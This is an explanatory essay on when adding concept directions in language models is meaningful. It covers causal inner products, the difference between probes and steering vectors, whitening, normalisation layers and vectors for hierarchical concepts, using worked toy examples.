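# When adding concept directions in language models is meaningful: inner products, hierarchy and categories

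## Concept directions and what it means to add them

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of a text. To do this, it turns the text into vectors, which are lists of numbers, often several thousand long. Many properties of text appear to correspond to directions among these vectors. For example, moving a vector along one direction makes French output more likely, and moving it along another makes words for women more likely. The claim that models represent concepts in this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. If it holds, one might expect that adding both directions to a vector makes French words for women more likely. Whether it does depends on the angle between the directions, their lengths, and where in the model one adds them.

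The precedent for such sums is the word-vector analogy, in which the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near the vector for "queen". The method had uneven success. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026), GloVe word vectors reportedly solved 75% of one collection of analogies but fewer than 30% of a larger one.

### From text to next-token probabilities

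Language models take in and produce text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) treats a model as two maps. The first takes a text x to a vector λ(x), called the context embedding, and contains nearly all of the model's computation. The second is a lookup table that takes each token y to a fixed vector γ(y), called its unembedding vector. In the version of LLaMA-2 that the paper uses, the table has 32,000 tokens and each vector has 4,096 entries.

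The dot product of two vectors multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. The dot product λ(x)·γ(y) is the score of token y after text x, and the softmax function turns scores into probabilities:

P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x)·γ(y′))

The sum in the denominator runs over every token y′ in the vocabulary, so that the probabilities add up to one.

A made-up model with four tokens and two-dimensional vectors can illustrate most of what follows. Let the unembedding vectors be (0, 0) for "king", (2, 0) for "queen", (1, 2) for the French "roi" and (3, 2) for "reine". Suppose the text "Long live the" has the context embedding (−1, 0). The scores are then 0, −2, −1 and −3, and the probabilities are about 64% for "king", 9% for "queen", 24% for "roi" and 3% for "reine".

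### Concepts as directions

Park and colleagues define a concept as a factor of variation that the context influences and that in turn influences the output, such as the output's language or the sex of the person it describes. They work with two-valued concepts, or contrasts, and give each an order, such as male to female or English to French, so that a plus sign always means "towards female" or "towards French". Pairs of tokens that differ only in that concept, such as "man" and "woman" or "king" and "queen", identify the contrast. Two concepts are causally separable if their values can occur in every combination. Male to female and English to French are causally separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English to French and English to Russian are not, because no word is both French and Russian.

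The hypothesis can now be stated exactly. A contrast has a direction among the unembedding vectors if the differences between its word pairs are all positive multiples of one another. For the male-to-female contrast, γ(queen) − γ(king) must be a positive multiple of γ(woman) − γ(man), and likewise for every other pair. The multiple may differ from pair to pair. In the made-up model, the male-to-female difference is (2, 0) in both languages and the English-to-French difference is (1, 2) for both sexes, so each contrast has a direction.

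The usual way to compare these two directions is by the cosine of the angle between them, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. A vector's length is the square root of its dot product with itself. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, −1 when they point in opposite directions, and 0 when they are orthogonal, meaning at right angles. For (2, 0) and (1, 2), the dot product is 2 and the cosine is about 0.45.

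That answer depends on the choice of inner product. An inner product is any rule of the form x′My, where x′ is x written as a row and M is a symmetric matrix that is positive definite, meaning that x′Mx is positive for every nonzero x. The ordinary dot product uses the identity matrix as M. If M instead has rows (2, −1) and (−1, 1), it sends (1, 2) to (0, 1), whose dot product with (2, 0) is zero, so the two directions are orthogonal under this inner product. The model's scores do not depend on M, because each score pairs a context embedding with an unembedding vector. The choice of M matters only for comparing two directions of the same kind.

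### Why effects on log-odds always sum

The log-odds of two tokens is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. In that ratio the two softmax denominators are identical and cancel, which leaves

log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x)·γ(queen) − λ(x)·γ(king) = λ(x)·d,

where d stands for γ(queen) − γ(king). The log-odds is therefore linear in the context embedding. Now add two vectors u and v to that embedding:

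(λ(x) + u + v)·d = λ(x)·d + u·d + v·d

Adding both u and v changes the log-odds between any two tokens, in any context, by exactly the sum of the changes from adding each vector alone. This holds even for random vectors, so it doesn't depend on u and v representing concepts. Finding that log-odds effects sum at the output layer therefore confirms little more than that the model ends in a softmax.

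The vector meant for one concept may not be selective, so adding it may also change the other concept. Because the effects sum exactly, the total includes this off-target effect in full. The table gives the changes in two log-odds of the made-up model.

| Vector added | "queen" over "king" | "roi" over "king" |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), the male-to-female difference | +4 | +2 |
| (1, 2), the English-to-French difference | +2 | +5 |
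| (3, 2), their sum | +6 | +7 |
| (2, −1) | +4 | 0 |
| (0, 2) | 0 | +4 |
| (2, 1), their sum | +4 | +4 |

In the upper half, each vector also moves the other concept, so the sum overshoots on both. In the lower half, each vector moves only its own concept, so the sum moves both by the intended amounts. Up to length, the selective vectors (2, −1) and (0, 2) are the results of applying the matrix M above to the two differences. This is the idea behind the causal inner product, under which causally separable concepts have orthogonal directions. In general, Park and colleagues require a vector that steers a concept to have a positive dot product with that concept's own unembedding direction and a dot product of zero with the direction of every causally separable concept.

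The other difficulty is length. Like (2, −1), the vectors (0.2, −0.1) and (20, −10) raise the odds of "queen" against "king" without changing the language. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) conclude in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* that a direction has no magnitude, so such representations cannot be composed by adding them. Adding (0, 2) to (2, −1) multiplies the odds of "roi" against "king" by about 55, while adding (0, 0.2) multiplies them by about 1.5, yet both added vectors represent English to French equally well. "Female and French" thus corresponds to a wedge of directions between (2, −1) and (0, 2). A sum has a definite meaning only for concept vectors whose length carries information, and Park, Choe and colleagues derive such a length for some concepts. People who steer models usually set the length by hand. *Towards Steering without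 Sacrifice* (2026), for example, writes the operation as h + αv, where v is the steering direction and α is a separate number for the strength.

### Reading a concept and changing it

The upper half of the table shows that using a probe as a steering vector can be a mistake, and it is an easy one to make in practice. A probe is a vector w whose dot product with a model's internal vector h indicates whether a concept is present. A steering vector is added to h to change the output. In the made-up model, (2, 0) is a perfect probe for male to female, because its dot product with the context embedding is exactly the log-odds of "queen" over "king". But adding (2, 0) to the context embedding also pushes the output towards French.

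*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) calls adding a probe to a context embedding a type mismatch. A probe is a function that takes in context embeddings and returns numbers, so it belongs with the unembedding vectors. Adding it to a context embedding assumes that the two spaces share one ordinary geometry. Park, Choe and Veitch had already pointed out that trained probes can also pick up information about correlated concepts. If French text were disproportionately about men, a probe for language could absorb information about gender, or the reverse.

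The gap also appears in measurements of real models. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, built a continuous family of directions for truthfulness and for sentiment in three models. The mean difference, which is the average internal vector of texts with the concept minus the average for texts without it, is at one end. Towards the other end, the family gives less weight to directions along which texts of the same class vary widely, which helps a probe separate the classes. They compared steering effects at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probe was. For truthfulness, the best probe had only 21–64% of the mean difference's steering effect. For sentiment, it steered about as well as the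 mean difference, so a good probe can happen to be a decent steering vector.

One explanation, from *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026), is that learned probes use directions that predict a concept but have little effect on later computation. Restricting the probes to directions with a large effect on later computation substantially improved steering and left detection largely intact. So two vectors may each detect their concept almost perfectly and still be the wrong vectors to add to combine the concepts.

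### Probabilities do not sum

When two vectors are added, their effects on the log-odds between two tokens add up, but their effects on probabilities do not. In the made-up model, adding the vector (2, −1) raises the probability of "reine" from 3% to 24%, and adding (0, 2) raises it from 3% to 11%. Adding both raises it to 84%, far more than the two gains combined.

Users mostly care about a concept across many words. Park, Nief and colleagues measure a concept's probability as the total probability of all its target words, such as the female ones, divided by the total for target and base words together. The log-odds of one set of words against another involves the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, so it is not linear in the words' scores. Suppose two female words and one male word start with equal scores, and a vector raises the female words' scores relative to the male word's by 3 and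 1. Adding the vector once raises the log-odds of the female set by 2.43. Adding it again raises them by another 2.89, because the faster-rising word now has most of the set's probability.

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives how token probabilities change with the steering strength α in a simplified model. As α grows, the probability of the target concept's tokens rises along an S-shaped curve, while the probabilities of most single tokens rise to a peak and then decline. The decline follows from the softmax, because a token gains probability only while steering raises its score faster than the average rate across tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. That average rate increases as the tokens favoured by steering become more probable. Experiments on eleven language models showed mostly the same shapes.

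Probability can also shift to words unrelated to the concept. Park, Nief and colleagues gave the model Gemma-3-4B an unfinished sentence ending in "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", and added a probe for the contrast between a verb's base form and its third person. The target forms eventually became the most likely as the strength increased, but at intermediate strengths much of the probability went to the unrelated token "to". The log-odds of "maintains" over "maintain" don't show this, since they compare only those two words.

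### Adding vectors in earlier layers

Exact summing holds for vectors added just before the model computes its scores. Most steering happens earlier. A transformer, the usual design for language models, passes a running vector through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write the scores after steering in an earlier layer as

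LN(h + αv + R(α)) Wᵀ

Here h is the final vector the model would have produced without steering, W holds all the unembedding vectors, LN is a normalisation step that rescales its input, and R(α) is the total change in the later layers' contributions caused by the added vector. The effects of two steering vectors need not add, because their joint R term can differ from the sum of their separate R terms and because LN is not linear. As α grows without limit, the scores approach LN(v)Wᵀ whatever the prompt, so doubling a very strong steering vector changes almost nothing.

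The theorems about concept directions therefore cover the last layer only. Lee and colleagues stress this restriction and note that experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure, and the most effective steering, in the middle layers instead. A result about the last layer may still be a good guide to earlier layers, but experiments are needed to test this.

### A criterion for additive composition

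The phrase "additive composition" often means only injecting several steering vectors at once. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) uses it that way and describes earlier results as mixed. Judging whether the injection worked requires a stricter definition.

Let u be a vector for concept W and v a vector for concept Z. Write ΔW(u) for the change that adding u causes in the log-odds of two tokens that differ only in W, and define ΔZ in the same way. The two vectors compose additively if

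- ΔW(u + v) = ΔW(u)
- ΔZ(u + v) = ΔZ(v)
- the log-odds for every other concept that is causally separable from both stay where they were.

The equations should hold for every pair of tokens that shows the concept, in every context, although real measurements can satisfy them only approximately. The criterion doesn't detect probability moving to unrelated words, so careful experimenters also track the total probability of the words that express the concept.

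Testing the criterion in an earlier layer requires separate runs with u, with v and with both. The shortfall ΔW(u + v) − ΔW(u) is the sum of the off-target effect ΔW(v), measured by adding v alone, and a remainder that arises only when both are added. At the output layer, the remainder is always zero, and the first two equations reduce to requiring that v have a dot product of zero with the unembedding differences for W, and u with those for Z.

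## The causal inner product and independent concepts

Park and colleagues derive a way to compute selective steering vectors from pairs of words, without any example texts. They multiply a concept's unembedding direction by the inverse of the covariance matrix of all unembedding vectors. The derivation needs several theorems and one assumption about the vocabulary.

### Measuring a concept and changing it

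Park and colleagues call two tokens a counterfactual pair if they differ only in a contrast W, as "king" and "queen" differ only in gender. They assume that the token always determines W's value, so "king" always means male.

If a concept W has an unembedding direction w, the log-odds for any of its word pairs is α λ(x)·w, where α is positive and depends on the pair but not on the context x. This result, the measurement theorem, means that one vector estimated from a handful of word pairs serves as a probe for the concept in any context.

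For steering, the paper compares pairs of contexts, such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". The second context should make female words more likely. For a given sex, it should leave the probabilities of every causally separable concept as they were. If the context embeddings of all such pairs differ by positive multiples of one vector u, then u is the steering direction for W. By the measurement theorem, the two requirements amount to

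u·w > 0 and u·z = 0

for the unembedding direction z of every concept Z that is causally separable from W. The intervention theorem follows at once. Adding cu to a context embedding changes the log-odds of a W pair by αc(u·w), which grows with c, and leaves the log-odds of every Z pair unchanged.

In d dimensions, these conditions determine u up to its length only if d − 1 concepts are causally separable from W and their directions form a basis together with w. This means that every vector is a unique combination of these directions. For LLaMA-2, this requires 4,095 concepts, but the paper studies 27. A vector that is selective among a few dozen listed concepts may still change unlisted ones.

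### An example in two dimensions

Let the unembedding directions be w = (1, 0) for W and z = (1, 1) for Z, and suppose for simplicity that the pairs differ by exactly these vectors. The table gives the changes in log-odds.

| Vector added | W | Z |
|---|---|---|
| w = (1, 0) | +1 | +1 |
| z = (1, 1) | +1 | +2 |
| w + z = (2, 1) | +2 | +3 |
| u = (1, −1) | +1 | 0 |
| v = (0, 1) | 0 | +1 |
| u + v = (1, 0) | +1 | +1 |

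Steering with the sum of the unembedding directions moves the two log-odds by 2 and 3. The correct steering vectors are u and v, and their sum moves each log-odds by 1.

The raw cosine between two vectors does not show whether they compose. The vectors u and v compose perfectly even though they are 135° apart, with a cosine of −0.71. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but adding both moves the log-odds by 1 and 2, because (1, 0) also moves Z.

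### Why training does not fix the angles

Park and colleagues also argue that raw cosines are arbitrary, because models with identical behaviour can have different ones. Take any invertible matrix A, which is a linear map that one can undo, and any fixed vector b. Replace every unembedding vector γ(y) by Aγ(y) + b and every context embedding λ(x) by A⁻ᵀλ(x), where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of A with rows and columns exchanged. The new score of token y is

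(A⁻ᵀλ(x))·(Aγ(y) + b) = λ(x)·γ(y) + (A⁻ᵀλ(x))·b

The two matrices cancel. The last term is the same for every token, so the softmax removes it, and the probabilities in every context stay the same. The training objective depends on the vectors only through these probabilities, so it has the same value for every version.

In the example, we could stretch the second coordinate of the unembedding vectors tenfold and shrink that of the context embeddings tenfold. The direction z becomes (1, 10), and its cosine with w falls from 0.71 to 0.10. With the opposite change, z becomes (1, 0.1) and the cosine rises to 0.995. Steering works as before in both cases, because steering vectors change in the same way as context embeddings, so the dot products of u with w and z stay the same.

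If two models of this form always give the same probabilities, their vectors differ only by such a replacement, as *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) notes and *All or None* (2024) proves under weaker assumptions than earlier work. The probabilities must match exactly for this to hold. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) constructs pairs of models with almost the same output distributions whose vectors differ by a nonlinear map, so two models that behave alike on every benchmark need not share any concept geometry.

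Training may still favour some representations over others, even though the objective does not distinguish between them. Park and colleagues suggest that initialisation or some implicit regularisation may explain why raw angles work fairly well in LLaMA-2. Other models are not guaranteed to share this tendency.

### The causal inner product

If training does not supply an inner product, we have to choose one on other grounds. Park and colleagues base the choice on what the concepts mean, requiring a causal inner product to satisfy w′Mz = 0 whenever concepts W and Z are causally separable.

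This choice also makes Mw a steering direction for the concept. The dot product of Mw with every causally separable direction z is w′Mz = 0, and its dot product with w is w′Mw > 0. These are the conditions for the steering direction u. Multiplying by M, the matrix that defines the angles, therefore converts each concept's unembedding direction into its steering direction. Steering directions can then be found from word pairs, which are easy to collect, instead of from pairs of prompts that differ only in the target concept, which are hard to find.

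In the example, the matrix M with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2) gives the two correct steering vectors, Mw = (1, −1) and Mz = (0, 1). It also makes w and z orthogonal, since w′Mz = 0. Steering vectors belong to the other space, so their inner product uses the inverse of M, which has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). The steering vectors u and v are also orthogonal under that inner product.

One can also choose coordinates in which each concept has the same vector for measuring and for steering. Let A be a matrix with A′A = M, for example the one with rows (1, −1) and (0, 1). Then A sends w to (1, 0) and z to (0, 1), while A⁻ᵀ sends u to (1, 0) and v to (0, 1). In these coordinates, the ordinary dot product is the causal inner product. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) builds on this shared space and restates the two conditions for a concept vector there. The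 vector should make its own attribute more likely, and it should do so without changing the probability of causally separable attributes.

A causal inner product may not exist. At most d nonzero vectors in d dimensions can be mutually orthogonal, so a model with directions for more than d mutually separable concepts has no causal inner product. With d or fewer concepts, orthogonality can be trivial. If the columns of a matrix G are any d linearly independent directions, choosing M = (GG′)⁻¹ makes them orthogonal, whatever they represent. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* uses the same formula to make atoms, its proposed basic units of representation, orthogonal. Orthogonality is therefore evidence about concepts only if M is derived from something other than the directions being tested.

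### Estimating it from the vocabulary

Park and colleagues take M from the vocabulary as a whole. They reason that knowing one concept's value for a random word helps little in predicting the value of a causally separable concept. For instance, knowing that a random vocabulary entry is French hardly helps in guessing whether it refers to a man or a woman. Formally, they assume that the projections u·γ and v·γ are independent when γ is the unembedding vector of a token drawn uniformly from the vocabulary. The proof needs only that they are uncorrelated. The assumption does not extend to words drawn from running text, where such concepts may well be correlated.

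Suppose that d mutually separable concepts have directions that form a basis. Scale each direction to length 1 under M and put them into the columns of G, so that G′MG is the identity matrix I. The columns of MG are the steering vectors, and because their projections are uncorrelated, the covariance matrix of those projections is diagonal:

G′M Cov(γ) MG = D⁻¹

Here Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, which records how much each coordinate varies over the vocabulary and how the coordinates vary together. Solving the two equations gives

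M⁻¹ = GG′ and Cov(γ) = GD⁻¹G′

Setting D to the identity yields the formula that the paper uses, M = Cov(γ)⁻¹.

This last step is a convention. A symmetric matrix M has d(d + 1)/2 free entries, and making d directions orthogonal imposes d(d − 1)/2 constraints. The d remaining degrees of freedom are the diagonal entries of D, and Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing them. For the d concepts in the basis, the choice affects only the lengths of their vectors. In the example, the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1.25) also makes w and z orthogonal, and it yields the steering vectors (1, −1) and (0, 0.25), which point in the same directions as before. But the direction w + z has a cosine of 0.71 with w under the original matrix and 0.89 under this one. The convention therefore matters for concepts that overlap with several others and for any claim about a concept vector's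 length.

Changing coordinates so that the covariance matrix becomes the identity is called whitening. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), which compares concept directions across languages, writes it as Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − E[γ]), where E[γ] is the average unembedding vector. Whitened cosines avoid the arbitrariness of raw ones. If one replaces γ by Aγ, the covariance matrix becomes A Cov(γ) A′, and the inner product of two transformed directions is

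(Aw)′ (A Cov(γ) A′)⁻¹ (Az) = w′ Cov(γ)⁻¹ z

so it has the same value in all coordinates.

Whether that value is correct depends on the vocabulary. Let "king" be (0, 0), "queen" (1, 0), "roi" (1, 1) and "reine" (2, 1), with W as male to female and Z as English to French. The covariance matrix has rows (0.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25), and its inverse is 4M, so whitening recovers the causal inner product up to a factor of four, which does not affect angles. If "reine" is deleted, the inverse covariance becomes three times the matrix with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2), and the cosine between w and z is 0.5 instead of 0. The computed steering vector for W then points along (2, −1), and steering along it changes the log-odds of "roi" over "king" half as much as the log-odds of "queen" over "king". Real vocabularies have such gaps. In LLaMA-2, for example, "princess" is split into two tokens and has no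 single unembedding vector.

Park and colleagues checked the assumption in LLaMA-2 and found that the projections for male to female and English to French were uncorrelated over the vocabulary. But when M is the inverse covariance, the covariance of the two projections equals w′Mz, so the check only repeats the finding that the two directions are orthogonal.

Some practical evidence suggests that whitening helps. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on unembedding vectors. These networks learn to write each vector as a sum of a few features. Without whitening, the features had no coherent meaning. This is a judgement about the features of one method, and it does not show that whitened angles follow causal separability. Critics also argue that whitening makes almost any two directions nearly orthogonal.

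### What a final normalisation layer changes

The argument that angles are arbitrary lets A be any invertible matrix, but most current models restrict A because they normalise the vector just before scoring. The common method, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant called a gain. The division gives all vectors the same length, so before the gains are applied they lie on a sphere. A general linear map turns this sphere into an ellipsoid, so the normalisation could not produce the transformed vectors. Only rotations and reflections map the sphere to itself, and they preserve angles.

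This restriction is visible in the model's outputs, because scores are a linear function of points on a sphere and therefore lie on an ellipsoid. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) showed that fitting this ellipsoid recovers the last layer up to a rotation or reflection, rather than only up to an invertible matrix. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) tested four current open-weight models and found that each model's outputs lay several orders of magnitude closer to its ellipsoid than other models' outputs did. The outputs contain the information needed to determine the ellipsoid, although fitting it is infeasible in practice for a large model. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) shows that the remaining rotation cannot be recovered from the outputs. This rotation does not affect cosines.

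So the argument fails for the unembedding vectors multiplied coordinate by coordinate by the final gains, because the model's behaviour does fix the angles between them. It still holds for the vectors a model stores, which are the ones people usually download and compare. For example, a model with gains (1, 1) and stored directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) gives the same scores as one with gains (1, 0.1) and stored directions (1, 0) and (1, 10), but the cosine between the stored directions is 0.71 in the first model and 0.10 in the second.

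In many models, one can make the raw dot product of the stored unembedding vectors equal to any inner product without changing the model's function. One first absorbs all the gains into the neighbouring weight matrices. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) explains that rotating the vectors throughout the network then leaves its function unchanged. After such a rotation, one can introduce new gains at the last normalisation step and divide the stored unembedding vectors by them. These steps are enough to produce any inner product because every positive definite matrix amounts to a rotation, a stretch along the coordinate axes and the reverse rotation.

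Some model designs allow fewer of these changes. Gemma uses the same table of vectors to read tokens in and to score them, so rescaling one set also rescales the other. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that rotations are also ruled out in models that apply a gain to each layer's output before adding it to the running vector. Raw angles are less arbitrary in such models.

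Even an angle that the model's behaviour fixes may not be useful for composing concepts. If all gains in the two-dimensional example equal 1, the model's behaviour fixes the cosine of 0.71 between w and z, but u and v are still the pair that composes. The case for the causal inner product therefore depends on the requirement that a steering vector leave other concepts unchanged, not on the claim that angles are arbitrary. This requirement is a condition on dot products between the two spaces, and it holds or fails in the same way in all coordinates.

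### Probes and steering vectors transform differently

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) extends this analysis to probes and steering vectors anywhere in a network. If a change of coordinates multiplies a layer's activations by A, it also multiplies steering vectors by A, because they are differences between activations. It multiplies probes by A⁻ᵀ, because a probe's output must stay the same. Software stores both as lists of d numbers, so people can easily treat them as the same kind of object.

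The paper proves that in two or more dimensions, no rule converts probes into steering vectors consistently under all changes of coordinates, except the rule that always returns zero. If a rule is consistent, any coordinate change that leaves a probe unchanged must also leave its steering vector unchanged. These changes include every stretch and shear along the directions that don't affect the probe's output, and only the zero vector is unchanged by all of them.

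An inner product converts a concept's unembedding direction into a steering vector by multiplying it by a matrix. With a fixed inner product, this conversion is consistent under rotations and reflections, and also under uniform rescaling if only the direction of the result matters. The causal inner product gives the same steering vector whatever coordinates one starts in, because its matrix, Cov(γ)⁻¹, is computed from the unembedding vectors and changes with them.

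Yao and colleagues sort common measurements by how much structure they require. The dimension of a set of activations needs no inner product. Cosines and orthogonality need an inner product, but its overall scale doesn't matter. Lengths and steering strengths also need the scale. A single study can use measurements with different requirements. For example, a well-known study of refusal by Arditi and colleagues uses the same difference of means in two ways. When it is added as a vector, its length affects the result. When it is removed as a direction, only the line it lies on matters. Both uses work, but they are evidence for different claims.

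Whether a cosine is meaningful also depends on where in the network the vectors come from. In ordinary attention, which a transformer uses to relate tokens to one another, the model takes the dot product of a query vector and a key vector. Multiplying all queries by an invertible matrix and all keys by its inverse transpose changes no result, just as with context embeddings and unembedding vectors. The standard design has no normalisation that removes this freedom, so a cosine between two keys reflects the choice of coordinates rather than what the model computes. This change does not affect the model's main running vector.

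Yao and colleagues accept the objection that training produces one particular set of weights, whose geometry is a fact about the model people actually use. They reply that anyone who attributes the geometry to more than that model must show that it is stable across training runs, which studies rarely do. On the dispute about whitening, they say that an explicit inner product at least makes the disagreement precise, because both sides can then ask which inner product the claim of orthogonality relies on.

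### Does one inner product suffice for every context?

The causal inner product uses the same matrix whatever the text. Park, Nief and colleagues, among them all three authors of the 2023 paper, now argue that no single flat geometry of this kind captures how models use their vectors. They measure distance by the effect on the output, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a small change δ to a context embedding λ, the divergence is approximately

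½ δ′ Cov(γ | λ) δ

where Cov(γ | λ) is the covariance of the unembedding vectors with each token weighted by its probability in that context. The inner product that measures small changes is therefore different in every context.

The older matrix is the special case λ = 0, where all scores are zero and all tokens are equally likely, so the weighted covariance is the plain covariance over the vocabulary. Real contexts usually favour a few tokens strongly, and in a model that ends in RMSNorm, no text produces λ = 0, because normalisation gives every vector the same nonzero length.

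Their method, dual steering, moves λ in small steps. Each step Δλ solves

Cov(γ | λ) Δλ = εβ

where β is a probe for the concept and ε is a small number. This is the 2023 recipe with the weighted covariance in place of the plain one, computed afresh after every step. Suppose the probe gives the concept's log-odds correctly in all contexts, up to a constant. The paper proves that, of all context embeddings with a given probe reading, the one on this path has the output distribution closest to the original. If the probabilities also factor into a part for the concept and a part for everything else, it disturbs everything else as little as possible.

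The four-token example shows when the two recipes agree. With "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all present, the choice of sex is independent of the choice of language in every context, so the weighted covariance changes between contexts only as D does. Steps for W always point along (1, −1) and steps for Z along (0, 1), so one fixed vector per concept is enough.

Without "reine", the recipes give different vectors. If the remaining three tokens are equally likely, a small step along (1, −1) keeps the log-odds of "roi" over "king" constant but raises the probability of "queen" at the expense of both other words. A small step along (2, −1), the vector that looked wrong above, moves probability from "king" to "queen" and leaves the probability of "roi" unchanged. Which vector is selective therefore depends on whether the goal is to preserve log-odds or probabilities. The direction that preserves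 the probability of "roi" also changes as "queen" becomes more likely. By the time "queen" has 90% of the combined probability of "king" and "queen", that direction is (1, −0.1).

In experiments with Gemma-3-4B and MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches images to text, dual steering preserved the rest of the output better than adding the same vector directly. The advantage was smaller when that vector was the average difference between context embeddings. In that case, direct addition also kept the unrelated probabilities close to their original distribution, although their ranking could still shift considerably. The main comparison is with direct addition, not with the vector Cov(γ)⁻¹w, so it does not show how much a context-dependent matrix improves on the causal inner product.

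The method also fails in some contexts. If a context allows only "father" and "uncle", the weighted covariance contains no variation from male to female, so the equation for the step has no solution. Adding a small multiple of the identity matrix to the covariance fixes this, but it brings back the raw dot product in the contexts where the model is most certain, and the raw dot product depends on the choice of coordinates.

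The same geometry gives two ways to combine contexts by vector addition. Averaging two context embeddings behaves like "and". It produces an output distribution proportional to the geometric mean of the original two, which favours outputs that both contexts allow. In MetaCLIP-2, the midpoint between "a black dog" and "a white dog" makes a picture of a black-and-white dog more likely than either text does. Averaging the expected unembedding vectors behaves like "or", because it mixes the two distributions, so black dogs and white dogs both stay likely.

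The drawback of following the context when combining concepts is that a concept no longer has a fixed vector to store and reuse. After the steps for W, the covariance has changed, so the step for Z differs from the one computed at the start.

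## Hierarchies and categories as vectors with lengths

The causal inner product determines the angle between two concept directions but not their lengths, so it does not determine their sum. The 2023 theory also covers only contrasts expressed by word pairs such as "king" and "queen". Many concepts have no such pairs. No word differs from "dog" only in not being an animal, and a category such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish has more than two values. In their 2024 paper, Park, Choe and colleagues define a vector with a specific length for a single attribute such as "animal".

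The paper uses the coordinates described above, in which the causal inner product is the ordinary dot product. In these coordinates, g(y) is the unembedding vector of token y, and v(w) is the concept vector of an attribute w. The paper treats an attribute as the set of tokens that have it, so "dog", "cats" and "Tiger" all belong to "mammal". An attribute z is a child of w if every token that has z also has w.

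### Leaving child concepts unchanged

Leaving causally separable concepts alone, as the 2023 definition requires, is not enough for concepts with children. Being an animal is not causally separable from the contrast mammal to bird, because nothing can be a bird without being an animal. A vector that made animals more likely mostly by making birds more likely could therefore meet the definition, although it would mix two concepts. The stricter definition requires that adding any positive multiple of the vector, in any context,

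- raises the probability that the output has the attribute
- leaves unchanged every concept that is causally separable from the attribute or subordinate to it.

A concept is subordinate to another if all its values fall under a single value of the other. For example, the contrast between dog and cat is subordinate to whether a word names a mammal, because both are mammals. The contrast between dog and eagle is not subordinate to the contrast between bird and mammal, because a dog is a mammal and an eagle is a bird.

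The second condition requires relative probabilities among animals to stay fixed, both between mammals and birds and between any two individual animals. If animals become twice as likely, mammals must therefore become more likely too. For contrasts defined by word pairs, such as male to female, the new definition is the same as the old one, because nothing is subordinate to them.

### Where the length comes from

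Let u be a vector of length 1 that meets the definition for "animal". The choice between "dog" and "cat" is subordinate to "animal", so adding u must not change their log-odds. Adding u changes the log-odds by u·(g(dog) − g(cat)), so this quantity must be zero. The same holds for any two animal words, and for any two non-animal words, such as "oak" and "chair", because both fall under the value "not an animal". The dot product with u therefore takes only two values over the whole vocabulary. The value for animals must be higher, or adding u would not make animals more likely. We write b(w) for the gap between the two values.

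Adding one fixed vector to every unembedding vector changes no probability, so we can shift the origin until the lower value is zero. This gives the paper's theorem on lengths:

u·g(y) = b(w) if token y has the attribute w, and 0 if it does not.

Under this theorem, "cat" and "dog" have the same dot product with the animal direction. The paper then gives the concept vector the length b(w), so that v(w) = b(w)u. If several directions qualify, it takes the one with the largest gap. The dot product of v(w) with a token's vector is therefore b(w)² if the token belongs to the category and 0 otherwise. Adding v(w) for "animal" to a context embedding raises the log-odds of every animal word against every non-animal word by b(w)². In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) describe such ideal vectors as clean readouts of membership,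 but attribute the approximate version found in real models to word statistics.

Choosing the origin takes more care when there are many attributes, because they must all share the same one. Each attribute gives one linear equation for the origin's position. In d dimensions, d attributes with linearly independent directions determine the origin, and the equations from further attributes may not hold there.

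In their experiments, Park, Choe and colleagues use the average unembedding vector as the origin. If 1% of the vocabulary is animal words, their projections are 0.99b and those of other words are −0.01b, close to the theorem's values of b and 0. For an attribute that half the vocabulary has, the projections are 0.5b and −0.5b. The gap is b in both cases, so neither the direction nor the length of an exact concept vector depends on the origin. Estimates depend on it because they use averages of token vectors.

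The paper's estimate allows for projections that scatter around the two values. With E(g) and Cov(g) as the average and covariance matrix of the attribute's own tokens, the direction u is Cov(g)⁻¹E(g), rescaled to length 1, and the concept vector is

v(w) = (u·E(g)) u

The inverse covariance gives less weight to directions along which animal words differ, so the words' projections on u are more equal. The length is the average of these projections. The paper uses a regularised estimate of the covariance matrix because the vectors have more dimensions than most attributes have words.

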